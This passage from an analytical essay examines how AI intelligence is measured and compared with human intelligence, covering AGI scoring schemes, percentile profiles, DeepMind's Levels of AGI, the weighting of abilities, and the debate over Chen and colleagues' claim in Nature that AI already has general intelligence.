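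The idea is sound, but the figures are less reliable than they look because they depend on an arbitrary choice. Negative powers of zero are undefined, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny number, which also gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of zero. The tiny number seems to be a millionth of full marks. With a trillionth, the geometric mean would be about 4%.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score falls from 70% to 19%, because the model failed the sorting task. A strict enough list of skills would contain a zero for most people too. Someone who can't tell which of two notes is higher would score zero on that skill, but few people would take that as a sign of low general intelligence.

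Fourati's outside evidence is weak because it compares percentages that measure different things. He notes that 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean to GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 results, which were roughly 10% to 18%.

### What the cap does

The most important feature of the AGI score may be that no ability can earn more than ten points, a limit that Fourati's measure keeps. GPT-5 already had full marks for maths, so even solving famous open problems would not raise its total. If there were no limit, 53 points for maths would raise the total to 100%, even though GPT-5 still couldn't remember a conversation from yesterday.

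This scoring suits a definition meant to check whether any ability is missing, but it can never show an AI system ahead of people. An ideal educated adult gets all ten points for every ability, so a system can at best match that score, even if it speaks a hundred languages. GPT-5's 57% is the share of a checklist it met, so it isn't evidence that GPT-5 was "57% as smart as a person".

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its profile is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that a current model might earn the three reasoning points that GPT-5 missed, which would bring the total to 60%. Full marks for working memory, vision and hearing would raise it to 76%. These totals are guesses from other evidence, not test results, but they show how high a model could score without being able to store new information.

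Whether memory still scores zero depends on what counts as the system. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long contexts and search tools as "capability contortions", meaning workarounds that use a strength to hide a weakness. On that view, a saved note about a penicillin allergy is no substitute for remembering it. Burnell and colleagues, who recommend testing the whole system, would count built-in notes. Their approach is better for anyone choosing a product, since a patient with the allergy only needs the system to take it into account. Hendrycks and colleagues have a point about work that lasts weeks, where no one can write down in advance everything that will matter.

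Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, suggests closing the session after a test, waiting a day and giving the system similar problems without its earlier context. If its reasoning score fell from 70% to 30%, the first result would have shown something temporary. He also wants a separate measure of how much newly taught material the system retains between sessions.

### Percentile profiles and Levels of AGI

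Burnell and colleagues would give a system a separate percentile for each of their ten faculties, with no overall score and no cap at the level of an educated adult. They illustrate the method with invented systems and don't score any real model.

They say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the system wouldn't necessarily beat half of the people on all ten at once. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would beat only one person in 1,024 on all ten (0.5¹⁰) if the faculties were unrelated, and half of them if the same people always did well. Human abilities correlate positively but imperfectly, so the actual share is probably somewhere in between.

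Scoring at the 99th percentile on each of the ten faculties is a much stronger result than scoring above the median on each, and the correlations between faculties hardly matter. At most 1% of people beat the system on each faculty, so at most 10% beat it on at least one. The other 90% or more are behind it on all ten.

Percentiles don't measure how far a system surpasses the people in the sample. A system slightly faster than all of them gets the same percentile as one a thousand times faster. Percentiles are also uncertain because tasks may be badly designed or may test something other than the intended ability, and a system may give a different answer each time.

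Levels of AGI, which Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, sorts systems into six grades:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| No AI | Ordinary software, such as a calculator |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

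Each grade on DeepMind's scale of AI performance has a narrow and a general version, so a program can be superhuman at chess without being a superhuman AGI. The general version requires a system to perform at that grade across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023, DeepMind rated chatbots such as ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI".

The grades are clearer than "human-level", but Scientific American notes that the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general, or how to set the human benchmarks. These gaps matter most for systems with uneven abilities. For example, a system that is Virtuoso at maths but Emerging at remembering its clients has no obvious overall grade.

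### Bostrom's definition of superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues take their definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under that definition, a superintelligent system "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

This definition sets a much higher standard than most claims that AI is already smarter than people. A system needs a large lead almost everywhere, so the exact weight of each ability matters little. One that is brilliant at maths but slightly worse than people at most other things doesn't qualify. The definition still leaves room for disagreement, because "virtually all" permits a few exceptions and "of interest" lets someone count memory but not rhythm as important. It also doesn't specify how large the lead must be, or whether the comparison is with individuals or a whole research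 community.

A system could therefore be smarter than people in some reasonable sense and still fall well short of superintelligence, so a report that no superintelligence exists wouldn't settle whether any system is smarter than people in that weaker sense.

### Dominance

One profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the ten scores above, with seven higher scores and three ties. On that evidence, someone can call GPT-5 smarter without deciding how much weight each ability deserves.

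One agent can dominate another only on a limited list of abilities. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently at some point, they construct an environment that from then on always rewards one and never the other. An employer could likewise reward only people who answer every question wrongly. We wouldn't call those people the smartest, but to exclude such tasks we have to decide which tasks count.

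With people and AI systems, dominance tends to fail even on a short list. Here are two invented profiles, scored out of ten:

| Ability | AI system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 9 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 6 |
| Keeping new information | 1 | 8 |

Suppose an AI system scores 9 for recall, 8 for reasoning and 1 for keeping new information, while a person scores 4, 6 and 8. Neither scores higher on all three abilities, and with equal weights they tie at 18 points each. A quiz team might give recall 50% of the weight, reasoning 40% and keeping new information 10%, so the system would average 7.8 and the person 5.2. A family choosing a carer for a relative for the next year might give recall 10%, reasoning 30% and keeping new information 60%, so the system would average 3.9 and the person 7.0.

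When AI systems are better at some abilities and humans at others, the overall ranking depends on how the abilities are weighted, because either side comes out ahead if an ability it leads on gets enough weight. If one side is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights.

### Choosing weights by purpose

Reynolds argues that equal weights aren't neutral, because they imply that hearing matters as much as reasoning. He proposes weights based partly on the loadings of human abilities on *g* and partly on judgements about which abilities others depend on. His example weights, which include 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed, would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. The increase is odd, because Reynolds objects to giving so much credit to a system with no lasting memory, yet his example reduces the weight of memory storage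 from 10% to 7%. He presents the weights as a starting point and admits that they rely partly on correlations found in people, which may be a poor guide to what matters in a machine.

A better approach is to weight abilities by their importance to a particular job. A publisher choosing a fact-checker can give most of the weight to recall and search, and none to rhythm. Some jobs should also require minimum scores, since a system that forgets a patient's allergies shouldn't qualify for medical work, however much medicine it knows. OpenAI's charter effectively weights abilities for the whole economy. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so abilities count according to what they contribute to that work. Hendrycks and colleagues leave economic value out of their definition, noting that the iPhone can generate billions of dollars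 without being generally intelligent.

A natural objection is that weighting abilities by purpose abandons the idea of general intelligence. People call a friend smart without naming a job, and they usually mean that she would cope well with jobs nobody has thought of yet, which weights for known jobs can't capture.

Some researchers would give up the idea of a single scale of intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says in the Scientific American article that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems need different abilities, and those abilities can conflict. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

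The objection is stronger when comparing people with each other than when comparing people with machines. Suppose that, among people, the results of any two of ten tests have a correlation of 0.5. If one examiner averages the first five tests and another averages the other five, their averages will have a correlation of about 0.83. The examiners will mostly agree on who is smart even though they used different tests, so they can call someone smart without stating a purpose. A person and a language model can differ far more in their relative strengths and weaknesses than two people do, and then the choice of tests can determine which one scores higher.

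Chollet's definition keeps generality by measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, but a tester still has to choose which skills to try. Another option is to publish the overall result under many sets of weights for the different abilities. If a system beats a person under every set that a sensible critic proposes, it is fair to call the system smarter even if it doesn't beat the person on every ability. If the winner changes once memory counts for more than a tenth of the total, an honest claim has to include the weights.

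## The argument that AI already matches or exceeds human intelligence

One way to avoid choosing weights is to ask the less demanding question of whether AI systems have general intelligence, as nearly every adult does. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in Nature, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues answer that they do. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California, San Diego.

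### The argument in five steps

The philosophy news site Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is competence across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each.
2. It doesn't require perfection, every ability that humans have, or a human way of thinking.
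3. We judge that other people have it from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way.
4. Across many domains, the best language models perform at least as well as people we call intelligent.
5. General intelligence is the best explanation of such performance in people, so it is also the best explanation in models.

The second step relies on facts about people. For example, an excellent surgeon may be hopeless at chess and still be generally intelligent. Chen, the lead author, complains that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

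Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real people. The second, expert tier includes Olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people make. In February, Chen and colleagues placed the best models in the first two tiers. The Riemann proof might qualify for the third, although a mathematician guided the work.

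### Same behaviour, different causes

The argument's last step is an inference to the best explanation, which should take all the available evidence into account. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin compares it to judging fruit in a grocery shop. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that people have been making convincing fakes. Likewise, he argues, the fact that engineers built a system to produce the answers it gives is relevant evidence, and knowing it weakens the inference from those answers to intelligence. Chen and colleagues would call this reasoning an anthropocentric bias.

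He is right that the same behaviour can be better evidence in one case than in another. But he relies on the lookup table that Block described, and real models are far too small to work that way. He told another commenter that output alone could never persuade him, however good the results. New test results therefore can't refute his view, and it doesn't help anyone predict what a system will be able to do.

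Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, describes a similar objection from a letter to Nature. According to the letter, our concept of intelligence comes from human minds, which nobody designed, whereas engineers build language models and know that they work by predicting the next token. Vannacci concludes that the two aren't directly comparable. But knowing that principle explains less than the objection suggests. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, admits that "we do not understand why we were successful".

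In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how something functions, not on what it is made of. Anyone who rejects functionalism can accept all the test results and still reject the conclusion that AI matches or exceeds human intelligence.

### A mind without lasting memory

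Lasting memory is a harder case for the second step than chess or perfect pitch, because many other abilities depend on it. Chen and colleagues start from the definition of general intelligence as being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Many of those tasks take weeks, and a model's parameters don't change while it works on them.

When critics point to abilities that AI lacks, proponents generally answer that no individual can do everything. David Duffy, a Daily Nous commenter, more specifically compares models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have great difficulty forming new memories. Such a patient may still talk and reason well, and it would be odd to deny that she has general intelligence.

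That seems right, but she would also struggle to manage a project or keep track of her own medicines. Her case is much better evidence that models have general intelligence than that they have "human-level" intelligence, which is what the article's title is about. Stored notes narrow the gap for models, as they do for her, if the notes count as part of the system.

### No body and no goals of its own

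Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence needs a body. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence, although he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Two commenters on Daily Nous object to this argument. Daniel Story points out that controlling a body is one of the core abilities of the human mind, so a bodiless alien might be intelligent without meeting the article's own definition of general intelligence. Will Conner thinks the real issue is feedback. He argues that a generally intelligent system must respond to what happens around it, as Hawking did all his life.

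Conner's objection is the better one, and current systems partly meet it. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is responding to feedback, as is one working out the rules of a game in ARC-AGI-3, though a nurse lifting a patient gets much richer feedback. It is fair to ask how much variety general intelligence requires, but that is a different question from whether it requires a body.

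The four authors concede that models don't form independent goals and that even agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner objects that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals when the situation changes, and that an analogy isn't enough to rule this out.

An oracle that answered every question correctly would surely be intelligent. But deciding which question to ask is also a cognitive task, and TasteVal's comparison of models with expert researchers did not include it. The oracle reply is therefore better support for the claim that a model is intelligent than for the claim that it can do almost everything a human mind can.

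### Learning from text

Critics also call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail at truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that models do solve new problems, and mathematical results from autumn 2026 have made their case much stronger.

A related objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while models need enormous amounts of text. The authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, and by that definition the one who took a year is more intelligent. The reply works only for people who already think of intelligence as skill.

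The authors also say that a model has a picture of the world if it can predict what would happen under different circumstances. Ali Hasan, another commenter, objects that this ignores an argument by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book for manipulating the symbols, without understanding any of them. If Searle's argument is sound, correctly predicting what happens to a falling glass doesn't show that a system understands glasses.

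### Brilliant answers and strange mistakes

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) proposes the term "strange intelligence" for a mixture of superhuman abilities, subhuman ones and errors that few people would make. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that any single scale for measuring this would involve arbitrary choices. On this view, models could still be generally intelligent, but the term "human-level" is hard to interpret.

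Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that AI's abilities are uneven by arguing that humans lack some abilities too. An octopus can control each of its eight arms independently, and nobody considers humans less intelligent for lacking this ability.

This is a good answer to someone who demands every ability, but it deals less well with strange mistakes, which affect the fourth step. A teacher who sees a student solve three difficult equations can assume that the student can solve easy ones. Mancoridis and colleagues found that this kind of assumption failed for the models they tested, which often misapplied concepts they had just defined correctly. Tests therefore have to cover much more of a domain to show competence in a model than in a person.

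### A reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on a reply they published in *Nature*. They argue that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of flexible, reliable performance in new situations. They say the Turing test is easy to game, and cite the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which reportedly passed one with conversational tricks. They also say that models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and check their work.

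Their best evidence comes from a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident answers even if the text they received described the evidence as uncertain.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but companies can take years to make use of a new technology, so a small effect doesn't show that AI lacks intelligence. They also discount AI solutions to Erdős problems because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity, which can't be said of the Riemann hypothesis.

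### Mitchell, Bender and collective intelligence

Chen and colleagues limit their claim to cognitive tasks. Melanie Mitchell doubts that anyone can separate cognitive intelligence cleanly from physical and social intelligence, because human thinking develops in a body and among other people. A teacher explaining fractions, for instance, has to notice which child has stopped following. According to Quanta Magazine, Mitchell also thinks that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition.

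The linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin the term "stochastic parrot", rejects how the debate is framed. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term, not the name of a coherent technology. On that view, asking whether AI is smarter than people wrongly assumes that there is such a technology to compare with them.

Bender's best-known argument, published with Alexander Koller in 2020, is about an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two stranded people. When a bear attacks one of them and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears. A current chatbot would probably give her usable advice, so the example no longer works well as a prediction, though Bender can still maintain that the advice means nothing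 to the chatbot.

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) call the comparison a category error. They argue that human intelligence is collective, since scientists depend on shared methods and institutions, and on a language that millions of people have shaped. Groups can also outperform their best members. They say AI systems work in isolation and learn from a narrow part of humanity, because about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

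Critics are right that outperforming one person isn't the same as outperforming humanity. But a model that has learned from millions of writers also draws on collective knowledge, and AI systems can now work together. Sam Altman said in November that OpenAI had solved a Millennium Prize problem by having 10,000 agents collaborate for about four days with "no hierarchy", according to The National, which couldn't immediately verify the claim. If comparing AI with human intelligence is a category error, then people can't be called smarter than AI either.

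Only some of these critics deny that AI systems perform well, and their objections are the ones that better results could answer.

| Critic | Do they deny the performance? | Do they deny that it amounts to intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Partly, outside benchmarks | Yes |
| Conner | Partly, where a task requires forming goals | He leaves this open |
| Maudlin | Mostly no | Yes |
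| Vannacci | No | Says the comparison doesn't work |
| Salvaggio | No | Yes |
| Mitchell | Doubts that current tests measure it properly | Doubts that "cognitive" intelligence stands alone |
| Bender | Partly, as hype | Rejects the term |
| Rodriguez Louro and Rodger | Not on narrow tests | Yes |

### Altman and the smartest scientists

Altman claimed in Abu Dhabi that AI is now mostly smarter than the smartest scientists, a much stronger claim than the one in Nature. Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* reports that he said AI had still been behind "at the start of this year" (2026). OpenAI has made similar claims before. In 2025 it credited GPT-5 with "PhD-level" intelligence and was mocked for it, as Landymore (2026) recalls in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*.

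"Mostly smarter" could mean smarter than most of these scientists, or smarter than all of them at most things. Mathematics and TasteVal are some evidence that AI systems now beat leading experts at certain well-defined research problems. Neither covers running a laboratory or deciding what a field should study next.

Altman also told the audience, more modestly, that AI "mostly can do a lot of parts" of white-collar jobs. If being smart includes handling deadlines, colleagues and unclear instructions, someone smarter than the smartest scientists should be able to do a whole office job. His two remarks are consistent only if "smarter" means something narrower, such as being better at solving hard problems that someone has already stated.

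### Wang's three remaining gaps

Two days after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving. His central claim, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, is that models are now intelligent enough to greatly surpass people in every field, and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation".

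Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports Wang's reasoning. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 began solving the hardest problems in a US school mathematics contest, which Wang thinks demand far more intellectual ability than most engineers or business people need in their daily work. He says models still couldn't do that work because they lacked specialist knowledge, context and practical execution, but that two years of progress on these problems made them good at coding and cybersecurity. He reasons the same way from the Riemann hypothesis, arguing that AI research is much less demanding, so models must be intelligent enough to automate all of it.

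This argument assumes that problems lie on one scale of difficulty and that anyone who can solve the hardest has enough intelligence for the rest. If so, a model that fails at an easier job must fail for some reason other than a lack of intelligence. A model could fail at every practical job and Wang could still say it was intelligent enough for all of them. His conclusion therefore depends on defining intelligence to exclude practical competence.

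That exclusion is reasonable for plumbing. A model that a hospital hasn't connected to its records lacks the means to act, like the pianist without arms described by Ryle's critics. The exclusion only partly fits experimentation. A chemical reaction may take a week no matter who runs it, but choosing the reaction and making sense of an odd result require thought.

Know-how is the hardest ability to exclude from a definition of intelligence. In AppSci-Bench, people found out more of what a client needed than the best model did. Working out what to ask a vague client is practical reasoning, which Chen and colleagues list among the domains of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as achieving goals in many environments, so they would have to count the model's failure too.

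Wang could point out that a brilliant young doctor also lacks know-how on her first day at a hospital, and nobody calls her unintelligent for it. But we expect her to pick it up within months by doing the job, whereas a model's parameters stay the same however much it is used, unless its developer trains it again. Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to gain know-how quickly from little experience. Wang's claim would be much more convincing if a model could learn an unfamiliar job as fast as a capable newcomer does.

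### Moving the goalposts

People who think AI already matches or exceeds human intelligence often accuse sceptics of changing the standard each time a machine meets it. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that a century ago, intelligence would probably have included fast calculation and memorisation, but that once computers excelled at both, people reserved the word for what machines still couldn't do. The essay adds that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, yet nobody concludes that humans "aren't truly intelligent".

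There is some truth in the charge that sceptics move the goalposts, but they do so only when they change what would count as success after seeing the result. Replacing a test isn't the same as changing that definition. If a school finds that pupils can pass its French exam by memorising 200 sentences, it should write a new exam, but it still wants to know whether they speak French.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in turn, accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI, which used to mean robust and flexible competence under new conditions. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the article treats "general intelligence" and "AGI" as interchangeable. Both sides could avoid some of this dispute by settling on definitions before they look at the results.

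### Declaring the definition first

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a procedure for doing so. It rates a definition of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test based on it
- whether it requires breadth across different domains
- whether it states if a system must set its own goals
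- whether it specifies the people or standard for comparison
- whether its threshold stays comparable over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, and who may certify success or change the rules. The audit produces no rating, and there is deliberately no total score.

Aguilera Briones then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Whether the claim holds depends on what the definition of AGI includes.

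| What the definition counts | Verdict, on evidence from 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|
| Results on a chosen set of tasks | Can be yes, if the set is broad enough and the results hold |
| Economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers broadly |
| Position on DeepMind's Levels of AGI | No, only "Emerging" |
| An educated adult's full range of abilities | No, mainly because of missing memory |
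| Efficiency in learning new skills | No, with 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in the best competition entry |

The claim is persuasive partly because it combines an easy condition with a demanding comparison. "Many tasks" lets the claimant choose the tasks, while "a well-educated adult" suggests someone with abilities beyond those tasks, such as remembering what happened last week. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can settle the claim publicly until the claimant specifies the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and the rule for certifying success. This conclusion leaves open whether the claim is true.

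A defender could answer that the stricter definitions are too demanding, since a system that can do most of an educated adult's paid work shouldn't also need a human kind of memory to qualify. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument about which definition to adopt, if people make it openly and disclose what they stand to gain.

The ratings are one person's judgements, and independent raters haven't checked them. The evidence is also old, and the verdict on learning new skills looks especially doubtful after GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI. Neither problem affects the main point, that the same system can meet one definition but not another.

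By this standard, Chen and colleagues do better than Altman because they state a definition and explain what it leaves out. Still, "almost all cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which tasks, or how many failures a system may have. Altman names a very demanding comparison group but no tasks or way of scoring them.

The choice of definition has had contractual consequences. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft would keep certain exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a declaration that an expert panel would verify. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raises the question of how those experts would decide. In April 2026, the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and removed technological milestones from the remaining payment terms. As a result, much less money now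 depends on whether OpenAI has reached AGI.
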